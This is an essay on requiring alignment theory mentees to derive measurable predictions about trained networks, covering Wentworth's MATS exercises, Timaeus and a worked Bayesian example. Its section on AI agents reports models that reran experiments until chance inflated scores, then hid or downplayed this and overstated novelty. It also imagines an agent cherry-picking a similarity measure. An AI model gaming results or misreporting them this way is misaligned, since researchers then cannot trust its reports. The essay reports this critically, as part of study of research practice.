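# Requiring theoretical alignment mentees to derive predictions about real machine learning systems

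## What the requirement asks and why some mentors impose it

Theoretical AI alignment research uses mathematics and conceptual argument to work out how advanced AI systems will behave and how their designers could make them pursue the intended goals. People entering the field often learn from a mentor in a programme that lasts a few months. Some mentors also require mentees to say what the theory implies about neural networks that researchers can train and measure today.

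In a hypothetical exchange, a mentee claims that learning systems converge on the same concepts. The mentor asks what one would see inside two image networks if that were true. The mentee suggests training both networks on photographs, from different random starting points, and predicts that if part of the first responds to dogs, part of the second will too. The mentor then asks whether two untrained networks would show the same match, and how poor the match would have to be before the mentee gave up the claim. By the end, the mentee either has a prediction that a measurement could contradict or has discovered that the claim does not yet imply anything about networks.

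### Why newcomers to theory get little correction

*My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sorts most alignment research into empirical study of current systems and theory about idealised agents. Theorists build frameworks, which are sets of definitions, theorems about them and informal arguments from both. Arb Research (2025), in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, describes agent foundations, a large branch of this theory, as a search for philosophical clarity and mathematical formalisations of things like agency, abstraction and optimisation strength.

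Researchers can quickly measure how much a new image classifier improves on older ones because the field shares test sets. No comparable test exists for a definition of agency. A proof checker can verify that a mentee's theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions are the right ones for a machine. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment group Timaeus, says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. AI systems now solve open mathematical problems, but Resolution thinks they are still worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. It says people acquire that judgment through long experience and intensive mentorship. Yet Resolution does not currently plan to hire anyone who needs much mentoring, and it acknowledges that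 this may reduce opportunities for newcomers.

Reviewers are scarce too. The Shallow Review's table of research agendas lists one to ten full-time people for natural abstractions, the same range for several other theoretical agendas, and three for the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to build a mathematical theory of agents. It lists 100 to 200 for reverse-engineering neural networks. These estimates are rough, since each entry took about two hours, but the theoretical agendas have so few people that anyone competent to referee a paper probably works with its author.

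Ordinary academic channels fill little of the gap. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, blame a lack of suitable reviewer pools and point out that careful foundational work often doesn't suit machine learning conferences because it improves no benchmark score. Online forums are fast, but the Alignment Journal, which the two later set up, calls their feedback extremely uneven and says that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. An earlier attempt at peer review, the *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), published nine workshop papers in its first issue. The Alignment Journal intends to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. When it announced its editorial board in 2026, it was still inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions in October.

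The subject matter also makes mistakes hard to detect. Cracks can reveal a bridge designer's mistakes, but the powerful agents that alignment theorists study do not exist. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as trying to understand "a phenomenon that hasn't occurred yet". *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build an institution that reliably distinguishes real solutions from fake ones, and that some of the theory will have to work on the first high-stakes attempt.

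In the *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Altair describes mentoring four fellows who put in about 1,000 hours on agent foundations over some three months. The fellows wrote four explainers and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair reports being unable to keep up with four separate technical projects, being very unsure of their own skill as a researcher and leader, and having produced no result in three years of research. The report contrasts the fellowship with comparable programmes that do yield papers, mostly from projects with an empirical core. In those projects, a participant forms a hypothesis, trains a small model and often has something coherent to write up even when the result is a surprise. One fellowship cannot show that experiments made the difference, and Altair also mentions the three months it takes to bring people up to speed,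 the time that explainers take, and a possible lack of skill as a mentor. Still, the contrast explains why the requirement appeals to mentors, since a mentee can learn from a small experiment within weeks that an idea is wrong, even if the mentor is unable to tell.

Wentworth, who set exercises of this kind in a 2022 mentoring programme, argues in *MATS Models* (2022) that only a tiny fraction of the exponentially large space of possible theories is true or useful. A theorist needs a great deal of information to find that fraction, he says, and the physical world supplies plenty of it. He thinks experiment without theory works no better, because the world has too many dimensions to explore blindly. Resolution makes the more defensive argument that moving back and forth between theory and experiment provides two different filters against false progress, so one may catch an error that the other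 misses.

### The vocabulary, with a cold bedroom

Suppose a woman believes her bedroom is cold because air leaks in around the window. That belief, together with what she knows about warm and cold air, is her framework. Before lighting a candle, she says the flame will lean inward at the left edge of the window and stand upright by the inner wall. She has made a *prediction*, which is a statement, derived from a framework before looking, about what a measurement will show.

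She may also say that the leak explains last winter's heating bill. That is a *retrodiction*, a derivation of something she had already observed. It has some value, because failing to explain the bill would count against her theory. But she knew the amount while building the theory, and could have fitted the theory to it without noticing.

The candle test rests on a *bridging assumption*, an extra assumption that connects the framework to a real measurement. Here, she assumes that a draught of this size would visibly move a flame. Her belief about the window doesn't guarantee that, so if the flame stands still, the window may be tight or the candle may not be sensitive enough.

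If the flame does lean, the radiator might be the cause, because warm air rising from it would disturb a candle whether or not the window leaks. This is a *rival explanation*, a different explanation for the predicted result. She can switch the radiator off, or look for a prediction on which the two explanations differ.

Or she can start with a shoebox, cut a slit of known width in one side, calculate the airflow and see whether it moves a candle flame. The shoebox is a *toy model*, which in alignment research means a small network or artificial task simple enough for a theorist to work out the framework's answer in full. Success with the shoebox shows that the method works where the answer is known, but she still has to test it in the bedroom.

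The mentee's claim about dogs has the same parts. Its subject is a trained network, meaning a neural network whose parameters have been learned from data. The mentee has to assume that a network represents a concept in a form the chosen measurement can detect. An obvious rival explanation is that the two networks match because they were trained on the same photographs, which would happen even if learning systems in general formed very different concepts. A toy version might use artificial pictures that vary only in shape and colour, so that the mentee knows in advance which concepts to look for.

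### What the mentor is not asking for

A theorem may hold for every agent that satisfies a list of axioms even if no trained network satisfies them, so a proof alone doesn't show that the theorem applies to real networks. The mentor wants to know whether it does, and under which bridging assumptions. Resolution acknowledges that, because its own theories and proofs will be toy ones, an empirical test could always add confidence, even to a formal proof.

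An illustrative demonstration does not meet the requirement either. A mentee can adjust a small network until two copies of it show matching features, then present the picture. This may explain the idea very well, but it is a weak test, because the mentee would have kept adjusting the network until the features matched. A prediction commits the mentee in advance to a result that would count against the theory.

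A theorist can also meet the requirement without becoming an experimentalist. The theorist still studies the framework, somebody else may run the measurement, and attempting a derivation can expose a missing assumption before anyone trains a model. The Alignment Journal's submission policy draws a similar boundary. The journal seeks claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and it welcomes experiments that check or probe such claims. It declines papers that only report what their authors found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish. It also invites conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". A mentor who asks for predictions wants the same precision, but about networks in particular, whereas the journal will accept a theorem with no experiment attached.

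### Three research lines that have tried it

The natural abstraction hypothesis, a more careful version of the mentee's claim, is that many different learning systems come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. Its theorists try to specify mathematically which summaries of the world different learners should share, and why. If they are right, researchers should be able to find corresponding concepts in separately trained networks.

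Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same function. It measures a model's effective complexity with the learning coefficient, and researchers use a local version of this coefficient to look for changes in a network's structure during training. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the local version, along with the training loss, among the quantities to track based on SLT. In early 2024 Timaeus, which works on applying SLT to alignment, said that one of its main uncertainties was whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models, especially language models.

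Selection theorems have the form "systems selected for X in environments of kind Y will have property Z". Training is a kind of selection, so such a theorem gives researchers a reason to look for the property inside a trained network. Researchers can also extend these results with mathematics alone. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow in Altair's programme, about a theorem on how general agents contain models of their world. Cifuentes extends the theorem to worlds that the agent can only partly observe.

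### Two assessments, and little direct evidence

One argument for the requirement is that a mentee who has to name a measurement finds out early which terms in the framework have no definite meaning, and that a failed prediction at least narrows down where the problem is. The argument against it is that it pulls theory toward whatever can be tested now. Present networks may lack the properties that make future systems dangerous, and a mentee who needs a result by the end of the summer will drift toward questions that present networks can settle. Altair, for one, finds it hard to see how experiments would bear on agent foundations at all. The requirement could easily have both effects on the same project.

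Direct evidence about mentoring is limited. A few mentors and organisations have documented the practice in exercises, project descriptions and statements of research policy, but they share no agreed rule. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with senior ones, hosts a stream on SLT whose mentors, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, expect most projects to have both a theoretical and an empirical part. In another MATS stream, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai of the research organisation Simplex start from a theory of how networks represent what they have learned. They have already found the theory's central pattern, which they call belief-state geometry, in the internal activity of networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their mentees may bring skills in mathematics, engineering or both. Other mentors ask for less work with networks. A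 MATS stream on heuristic arguments, a theory of how to explain network behaviour without full proof, lists experience with experiments on small networks as optional.

There appears to be no study comparing mentees trained with and without the requirement. Programmes publish retrospectives instead. The one for MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort reports that mentors improved their mentoring abilities by 18 percent on average, and after the summer 2023 cohort MATS promised to assess alumni careers six to twelve months later. Finding work in the field doesn't show that a mentee's theories were good. Figures for a whole cohort also combine mentors with very different habits.

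Comparing one stream with another would not settle the question either, because mentors choose their mentees. Murfet and Hoogland look for applicants willing to do hands-on machine learning experiments, and such people might do well under any supervision. A fair test would randomly assign similar newcomers to the two kinds of mentoring and have experts judge their theories some years later, but the field is already short of expert reviewers. Wentworth does not claim to have solved this. He reports that participants found his exercises valuable even when they did them only once, but says he has no idea whether the skills last.

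## Setting the requirement in a mentoring programme

John Wentworth ran the best-documented mentoring of this kind at SERI MATS (later MATS) in the summer of 2022. The programme had 31 participants and seven mentors that summer, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. Wentworth put his participants into teams of three and spent three weeks of the programme on training. Few of his exercises end in a formal prediction, but most require participants to say what an abstract idea would look like in the world.

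### Why theorists need experimentalists

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth counts the information that a theorist needs in bits. Each bit halves the set of possibilities, so ten bits can pick one theory out of about a thousand. If an account of how networks form concepts involves a hundred independent yes-or-no choices, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and a theorist needs a hundred bits to find the right one. The theorist can get some of those bits from logic, by ruling out contradictory versions. But many wrong theories are consistent, so the rest of the bits have to come from observation.

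Similar arithmetic rules out unguided experimentation. If a training procedure has twenty settings, each with ten possible values, trying every combination would take 10²⁰ training runs. A theory that only two of the settings matter would cut that to a hundred, and a few extra runs that varied a third setting could show that the theory was wrong.

Wentworth takes his historical example from Jason Crawford's account of the invention of the transistor. Researchers noticed semiconductors behaving oddly, thought of a theory to explain it and built a device based on the theory. The device didn't work quite as the theory predicted, so they had something new to explain and repeated the process. The failed predictions were useful because the same people were ready to revise the theory.

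This is a good argument for giving theorists data, but measurements of a small image classifier narrow down theories of more capable systems only to the extent that the classifier resembles those systems.

Few people are good at both theory and experiment, so each of Wentworth's teams had a theorist and an experimentalist. The third member was a "distillitator", Eli Tyre's blend of "distiller" (someone who writes up research clearly) and "facilitator". Wentworth credits the alignment researcher Nate Soares with the idea behind the facilitator role, which is that at most two people can work together to turn a vague intuition into a proof, and the second should only help the first express it. The facilitator asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but does not propose solutions or point out flaws, because it is easy to accidentally replace a half-formed intuition with someone else's.

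Wentworth limits teams to three people because a fourth usually ends up watching. He also didn't want the roles to be rigid. The experimentalist had to make sure an experiment's code got written if nobody else was writing it, but Wentworth encouraged theorists to write some of it themselves. He found experimentalists the easiest to recruit, since machine learning experience shows on a CV, and theoretical skill the hardest to recognise, especially in people who explain themselves badly. This gives mentors a further reason to ask for predictions, which offer some evidence of a theorist's skill when it is hard to judge from conversation.

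### The exercises, from intuition to measurement

Participants began by writing down everything they could think of about the systems that natural selection or training produces in complex environments. They used these notes as material for the later exercises.

In the Prototypical Examples exercise, a participant reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after each sentence to sketch a concrete example of what it might be about, without looking anything up. The partner's main job is to complain when the example is too vague, and Wentworth reports that practically nobody complains enough. The pair then does the same with an abstract argument. This gives the participant a specific case to check each further claim against. For a claim about concepts in networks, the case might be one network, one photograph and one group of neurons.

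The Conjectures exercise starts from an intuitive argument and should end in a mathematical statement. Wentworth's example is a host who wants ten people in one room on one night. The host has to send them all the same time and place, because the party will fail if half the invitations give a different one. The general claim is that anyone who steers part of the world into a narrow set of states must take actions that consistently point the same way. In a first formal version, the host must, in many of their actions, choose outcomes in the top few per cent for the expected value of log P′[X], where P′ is a probability distribution over states of the world in which the party happens.

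Throughout, the partner asks what each abstract term corresponds to physically, makes the participant repeat the general claim slowly, and asks what kind of mathematical object each thing in it is. Finally, the two of them "wiggle" the example by changing its details. The host could have picked Saturday instead of Friday, as long as every invitation agreed, so a formal statement that allowed only Friday would be too narrow.

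This exercise went wrong when Wentworth repeated it online that autumn with a new group. In the diary *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022), a participant describes struggling to find a suitable conjecture and using a statement that didn't really make sense. Wentworth replied that he had run the workshop badly. He explained that a conjecture needs some properties that the theorist assumes and others that follow from them, but many participants had only written a formal definition of a concept, so they had no claim. A mentor who asks such a mentee for a prediction won't get one, because a definition alone implies nothing about what a network will do.

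The Existing Evidence exercise requires no new experiment. Participants take a claim and ask what they would already expect to see in the world if it were true. They think separately, compare their cases in a pair or small group, and work out what the cases imply about the claim. In the online round, Wentworth applied this to AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Jury trials are a close analogy, and juries often get things wrong, which he took as a bad sign for the proposal. The diarist agreed but found good analogies hard to find for some other proposals.

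In Fast Experiment Design, a pair or small group takes a concept or argument and designs quick experiments to probe it. Wentworth wanted measurements that would show whether the hypothesis was true, false or confused, and that might also reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. He admits that the exercise relied heavily on his own feedback about whether a design did this, and that he had not yet made the standard clear enough for others to apply.

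Runtime Fermi Estimates are the most practical of the set, because a mentee who can make them knows which experiments will fit into an afternoon. A pair reads through a program and estimates how long the whole program and each major part will take, assuming a billion processor cycles a second, then runs it to check. Wentworth's programs computed the singular values of a matrix that describes how a network's outputs respond to small changes. For a matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, that takes very roughly 1,000³ operations, or about a second. With ten thousand of each, it takes a thousand times as long, or about a quarter of an hour.

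### Looking at the system

Wentworth's advice on experiments differs from requiring a prediction. He tells participants to find a good way to look at the system, and he places little value on confirming or refuting a single hypothesis, because a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information.

A yes-or-no test usually yields less than one bit of information. If a mentee assigns probability *p* to a yes, the expected information is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is one bit when *p* is 50 per cent, about 0.47 bits at 90 per cent and 0.08 bits at 99 per cent. Mentees therefore learn very little on average from a test they feel sure of passing, though they would learn a lot from failing it.

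Singular values illustrate Wentworth's alternative. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. If one value is large and the rest are close to zero, nearly everything passes through a one-dimensional bottleneck. Testing only for such a bottleneck would miss other patterns that a plot of all the values would show, such as three large values or a gradual decline. The corresponding directions show which combinations of inputs get through.

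Wentworth makes a harsher argument in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022). At a start-up where he once worked, he and his colleagues tested changes to the sign-up pages to learn what users cared about. He later found that slow servers had a far larger effect than anything on the pages. Swapping two screens had mostly changed when users met the delay, though it had seemed to show which content they preferred. He thinks most experiments go wrong in this way, and that even a precisely worded prediction usually fails to test what it was meant to test for the same reason. He recommends measuring many things at once to improve the chance of finding the real cause.

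As a reader pointed out in the comments, the drawback of this remedy is that the more variables a researcher measures, the more of them will correlate by chance. A mentee with a thousand plots and no prior commitment can find support for almost any theory. The mentee can still choose a rich measurement and write down several features of the expected result beforehand, such as the number of large singular values, the size of the gap below them and whether a second network shows the same directions. A rival explanation would have to match all of those features, and the mentee could still notice unexpected ones in the rest of the data.

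*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth's account of how he judges project ideas, applies the same thinking to the choice of measurement. He wants mentees to study a network's internals, every part of which they can in principle observe, as well as its behaviour. He also warns against assuming what form a concept takes there. A method that sorts a network into clusters of connected units will probably miss a concept stored as a pattern across many of them. One alternative is to change a single recognisable thing in the training environment and see what changes in the trained network. This weakens one of the bridging assumptions, because the mentee no longer has to guess where the concept is.

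### What the mentor has to decide

When to set the requirement depends on the mentee. Wentworth describes some people who stay abstract and never say what they would measure, and others who seize on the first measurement that comes to mind. The first group needs a mentor to ask early what they would measure. With the second, a mentor may do better to wait until the idea has become a conjecture, with its assumptions separated from its consequences.

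In one research sprint, Wentworth made this requirement part of the assignment. Every team received the same intuitive argument. A network that compresses its training data can store it in fewer weights, which leaves more weights free to vary without harming performance. Many more settings of the weights therefore give the compressed solution, so training is more likely to find it. The teams had to define the argument's terms so that someone could look for them directly in a trained network, but the definitions also had to suit very different systems, perhaps living ones. The teams also had to be able to turn the argument into a proof.

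One team worked on a related problem, how to tell whether two networks do the same thing internally. They trained 20 small networks to return the first bit of a five-bit string and another 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed bit for each string, then compared how much information the networks' layers shared. The graphs were hard to interpret. The team realised only afterwards that they had tested a proxy for their theory using a proxy for its predicted result, and that the steps between them were less certain than the theory. Members also regretted not deciding beforehand how each outcome would change their minds, and choosing numerical cut-offs without discussion between the theorists and experimenters. They had met the requirement to find something measurable but had not derived what the measurement should show, so a mentor probably needs to ask for the derivation at the same time.

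Another MATS team was more careful to commit to predictions in advance. Its members each recorded their predictions before reporting what they found inside a network that had learned to reach cheese in a maze, partly to guard against hindsight. They also invited outsiders to give probabilities, for example that a simple readout halfway through the network would locate the cheese with more than 70 per cent accuracy. Such forecasts help people report accurately what surprised them, but they test a framework only if the forecaster derived them from it rather than from general experience of networks.

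The mentor must also decide who runs the experiment. In Wentworth's teams this was mainly the experimentalist's job, which freed the theorist's time but created the kind of gap that troubled the sprint team. In his online round, everyone had to train a classifier on images of handwritten digits and analyse how its performance or outputs responded to changes in its weights. Two days later they tried to work out what they had actually measured. The diarist and some of the others got stuck on both days, and the diarist concluded that theory and writing suited them better for now. That is useful for someone choosing a career, but a mentor who wants to test a theory this month would do better to find the mentee a collaborator.

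Whether existing evidence should count towards the requirement depends partly on the resources that new experiments would take. Existing evidence can rule out a bad idea on the first day without a new experiment, so it makes sense to start there. It is weaker as support for an idea, since it usually amounts to a retrodiction. A mentor can avoid this problem by asking what the mentee expects to find in a published data set or publicly available network that the mentee has not yet examined. The result can still surprise the mentee, and nobody has to train a model.

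A programme of about three months limits what a mentor can require. After three weeks of training, Wentworth's participants had about ten weeks for research. He estimated that producing researchers with skills like his own would take closer to a year, mainly because they would need far more technical knowledge and long practice on very hard problems. MATS now runs for 12 weeks and gives each fellow $2,000 a week for computing ($24,000 in all) and a research manager who helps keep the project to a manageable size. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 per cent of them get in. A mentor can therefore expect one prediction about a small network within the main programme and leave a larger test to the extension.

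### Theory and experiment in one group

*Announcing Timaeus* (2023) describes a different arrangement, a "full stack" approach in which one organisation does everything from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established Timaeus's research agenda, worked with people trained in theoretical physics and with outside collaborators, including a statistician and a neuroscientist.

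Mentees joined the experimental side of this group's work. According to MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, which describes the Timaeus stream, applicants with a background in software development have priority and are not expected to know singular learning theory. Applicants spent ten hours on a small open problem and could copy freely from example code. Those who got in met Murfet weekly as a group and had more frequent one-to-one meetings with Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director.

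A mentee who joins such a group gets a framework, a method of measurement and colleagues who know how both can fail. A member of one of Wentworth's teams had to produce most of that from scratch in a few weeks. But the mentee who joins an established group may get less practice at deriving predictions, because the mentors have already decided which quantity matters. The mentee may measure that quantity competently for three months without ever having to ask why it matters in the theory.

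Timaeus also set out to test an assumption behind its own approach, that important structures in networks form in sudden changes during training, called phase transitions. In its announcement, it conceded that nobody yet knew how common these were and made finding out one of its top priorities, starting with small systems in which researchers could definitely show that transitions exist. Mentees in such a group can see their supervisors name a result that would count against their own research programme, whereas Wentworth's exercises relied more on a partner willing to be annoying.

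### AI agents and the price of an experiment

Much of the case for a separate experimentalist was that writing and running code took a lot of work, and AI agents now do a good part of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

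A mentee's first experiment falls on the easier side of that divide. It typically involves training a small network, extracting some numbers and plotting them, which doesn't require a large AI company's specialised software. Coding agents now routinely handle the digit-classifier exercise that participants couldn't complete in 2022. Heavy use of AI is still expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, more than a MATS fellow's weekly computing allowance. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top of the range was $23,000 a day.

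Agents do especially well when someone else has defined success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents devise training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery, which public benchmarks measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. A theory mentee has no such benchmark for whether a prediction follows from a definition, or whether a measurement captures what the definition was about.

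Agents also misreport their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. The better attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were.

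A coding agent is a dangerous assistant for a mentee with a favourite theory. Asked to check whether two networks share a concept, it might try several similarity measures and report the one that worked, and the mentee would have little reason to object. The mentee can guard against this by fixing the measure, the number of runs, the comparison with untrained networks and the result that would count as failure before the agent starts, and then reading the logs of every run as well as the summary. This takes some of the time the agent saved, but much less than writing the code would have.

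Easier experiments also change how mentors use their time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to verify output. A mentee can now bring ten sets of results to a weekly meeting when one used to be ambitious, but the mentor still has only an hour. The mentee has to choose which results bear on the theory and show how the theory led to them, and the mentor has to judge whether that derivation is sound.

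## Deriving a prediction and reading the result

A mentor can judge a derivation more easily if the mentee writes out every step. No mentor appears to have published a complete procedure, but the habits that Wentworth and others describe, and older advice from the philosophy of science, suggest one with seven steps. The mentee chooses a single claim, states it formally, lists the bridging assumptions, picks something to measure, names the strongest rival explanation, writes down what would count against the claim, and only then runs the experiment.

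### From a claim to a measurement

A mentee who thinks that learning systems converge on the same concepts is making at least two claims: that separately trained networks form the same concepts, and that something about the world determines which concepts those are. Suppose the mentee chooses to test the second, and proposes that networks favour features that leave traces all over a picture, such as the colour of the light, over features confined to one spot. People often test all their claims together instead of choosing one. A mentor can catch this mistake by asking what a failed prediction would mean, because the mentee will name several ideas that might be wrong and have no way to tell which one is.

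To state the claim formally, the mentee designs artificial pictures, each a grid of 16 tiles. Each picture has eight features, which are numbers that the mentee draws at random for that picture. Each feature changes the brightness of certain pixels. Four features are widespread, meaning that each changes pixels in every tile, so any one tile reveals it. The other four are local, meaning that each changes pixels in only one tile. A network has to compress the picture into four numbers, called the code, and then rebuild the picture from them. The claim is that the code will keep the widespread features and lose the local ones.

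The usual mistake is to leave an important word undefined, which usually lets mentees describe opposite results as successes. Pinson's *A research recipe for understanding-focused deep learning research* discusses the conjecture that training finds a subset of weights that happened to start with good values. Nobody can test that without saying what makes a starting value good. Pinson trained a small network to sort images into two classes and saw its neurons form groups, with the neurons in each group turning towards a shared direction. Neurons that started closer to that direction reached it sooner and then grew exponentially larger than the others in their group. A good start could therefore mean a small angle between a neuron's initial weights and its group's eventual direction, which researchers can measure.

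Next come the bridging assumptions, which fall under four headings:

- **Architecture.** Many image networks process small patches first, which might favour local features for reasons unrelated to the theory. The mentee uses a network whose first layer sees the whole picture.
- **Data.** The mentee makes the features independent of one another and adjusts them so that each accounts for the same amount of variation in the pixels.
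- **Optimiser.** The theory concerns the best possible compression, but training may settle on a worse one.
- **Finite size.** The theorem may hold exactly only as the number of tiles grows without limit, and these pictures have 16.

Mentees tend to leave out assumptions about whatever their framework doesn't cover, often the optimiser. The problem becomes visible later, when they notice missing assumptions only after a prediction fails, and notice only those that excuse the theory.

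Even specialists rely on unproved assumptions about the finite size of networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of how networks train, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Many theorists in this field study infinitely large networks because the mathematics is simpler, and hope that real networks closely approximate them. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that could not be achieved any other way.

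The same paper shows that a result can depend heavily on a setting that a theorist might never think to list. In an experiment reproduced from earlier work, a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the researchers multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the directions of those three neurons. When they multiply it by 30, the weights barely move, although the error still falls. Theorists call the first regime rich and the second lazy. A theory about learned concepts implies little about a lazy network, because its internal features are nearly the same random ones it started with.

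The mentee then needs a quantity and an estimator, which is a procedure for calculating the quantity from data. The quantity here is how much of each feature survives in the code. To estimate it, the mentee uses half the pictures to fit a linear formula that predicts the feature from the code, then scores the formula on the other half from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect). The gap is the average score for widespread features minus the average for local ones. It is easy to confuse the estimator with the quantity, but a linear formula will miss a feature that the network stores in a more complicated way. The confusion becomes apparent when a second, equally reasonable estimator gives a different answer. Simon and colleagues report such a case in research on whether large networks converge on similar internal representations, where the apparent convergence depends crucially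 on how researchers measure similarity.

### Before the experiment

The strongest rival explanation is that networks keep whatever accounts for most of the variation in the pixels. In ordinary photographs, lighting changes far more pixels than a small mark does, so a preference for lighting would fit both explanations. The mentee therefore gave all eight features equal weight. If the rival is right, each network will keep an arbitrary mixture of them, and the gap will be near zero on average. Mentees often choose pure chance as the rival because it is easy to rule out. When they do, a colleague who hears about the result can immediately think of a better rival explanation.

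The mentee now predicts in writing that at least eight of ten networks trained from different random starting points will have a gap of 0.3 or more. Fewer than eight will count against the claim. The mentee also fixes the training time and the estimator in advance, because trying several analyses makes it more likely that one will give the predicted result by chance. A coding agent needs such limits for the same reason. If the rival explanation is true and each analysis still has a 5 per cent chance of giving the predicted result, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of five independent analyses will give it. A reader should be suspicious of a write-up that doesn't give the number of analyses, or whose threshold doesn't appear in any dated plan.

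A mentee may be tempted to run the experiment early to have a look, and exploration is useful, but its results cannot also serve as the test. Pinson recommends exploring with a "playground", a very simple network and data set that show the phenomenon, until the mechanism becomes clear. She warns that a playground can be too simple to explain anything or too complex to formalise. A prediction about ten networks should then be tested on ten new ones. If its threshold sits just below the observed result, that suggests the mentee had seen the result before setting the threshold.

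### What a result is worth

Suppose the mentee had made a looser prediction, that the code of most networks would preserve at least one widespread feature fairly well. The theory gives this a probability of 0.9. The rival gives it 0.8, because an arbitrary mixture will usually include something widespread. By Bayes' theorem, the result changes the odds between the two explanations like this:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the theory is true) ÷ P(result if the rival is true)

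Success therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. A mentee who began with even odds would end up 53 per cent confident in the theory, so the experiment was hardly worth running.

The sharp prediction about the gap has a probability of 0.05 under the rival and 0.7 under the theory, since even a true theory can miss a numerical threshold. Success multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 14 and raises the mentee's confidence in it from 50 to 93 per cent. Failure multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, and lowers that confidence from 50 to 24 per cent.

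These figures assume that the bridging assumptions hold. Suppose they hold only half the time, and that when they fail, the result is as likely as it would be under the rival. The probability of the result under the theory is then half of 0.7 plus half of 0.05, or 0.375.

| Prediction | Probability under the theory | Probability under the rival | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by |
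|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| Sharp, assumptions sound | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Sharp, assumptions sound half the time | 0.375 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.66 |

In the last row, a success is still strong evidence, because the rival would rarely produce it, but a failure is much weaker evidence than before. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the success keeps about three-quarters of its weight and the failure little more than a third. Theorists with doubtful assumptions therefore gain a lot from a success and lose little from a failure. A mentor who wants failures to matter has to make the assumptions more reliable before the experiment. If the mentee raised the probability that the assumptions hold from 50 to 90 per cent, a failure would multiply the odds by 0.38 instead of 0.66.

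The mentee would learn more from a second experiment that relied on different assumptions than from running the same one again. If every run depends on the same doubtful assumptions, even a hundred failures cannot push the multiplier below 0.5. There was a 50 per cent chance from the start that the assumptions were wrong, in which case the runs would have failed even if the theory was true.

Karl Popper wanted sharp predictions for a related reason. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) held that a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. He admired relativity for making predictions that could easily have failed, and complained that followers of Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could adjust their explanations to fit any event. The rival's probability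 of 0.05 measures how risky the prediction is. Popper would have rejected the rest of the calculation, though, because he denied that evidence could ever make a theory probable.

It is useful to ask a mentee for rough estimates of these probabilities before the experiment, even though nobody knows them precisely and the calculation compares only two explanations when a third might be true. If the predicted result is about as likely under the rival explanation as under the theory, the mentee needs a different prediction.

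### When the prediction fails

Suppose the average gap is close to zero and only one network in ten passes 0.3. Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation, 1954) that a physicist can never test a hypothesis alone, only a whole group of hypotheses. A failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975).

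In the example, the theory and its rival start at even odds, and the assumptions hold half the time. If the prediction fails, there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival is right, a 30 per cent chance that the theory is true but an assumption failed, and a 10 per cent chance that the theory and assumptions were both sound and the networks happened to miss the threshold. When a prediction fails, as one from the natural abstractions work did on networks for handwritten digits, the theorist has to look for the fault. It makes sense to begin with the checks that take the least effort and that the others depend on.

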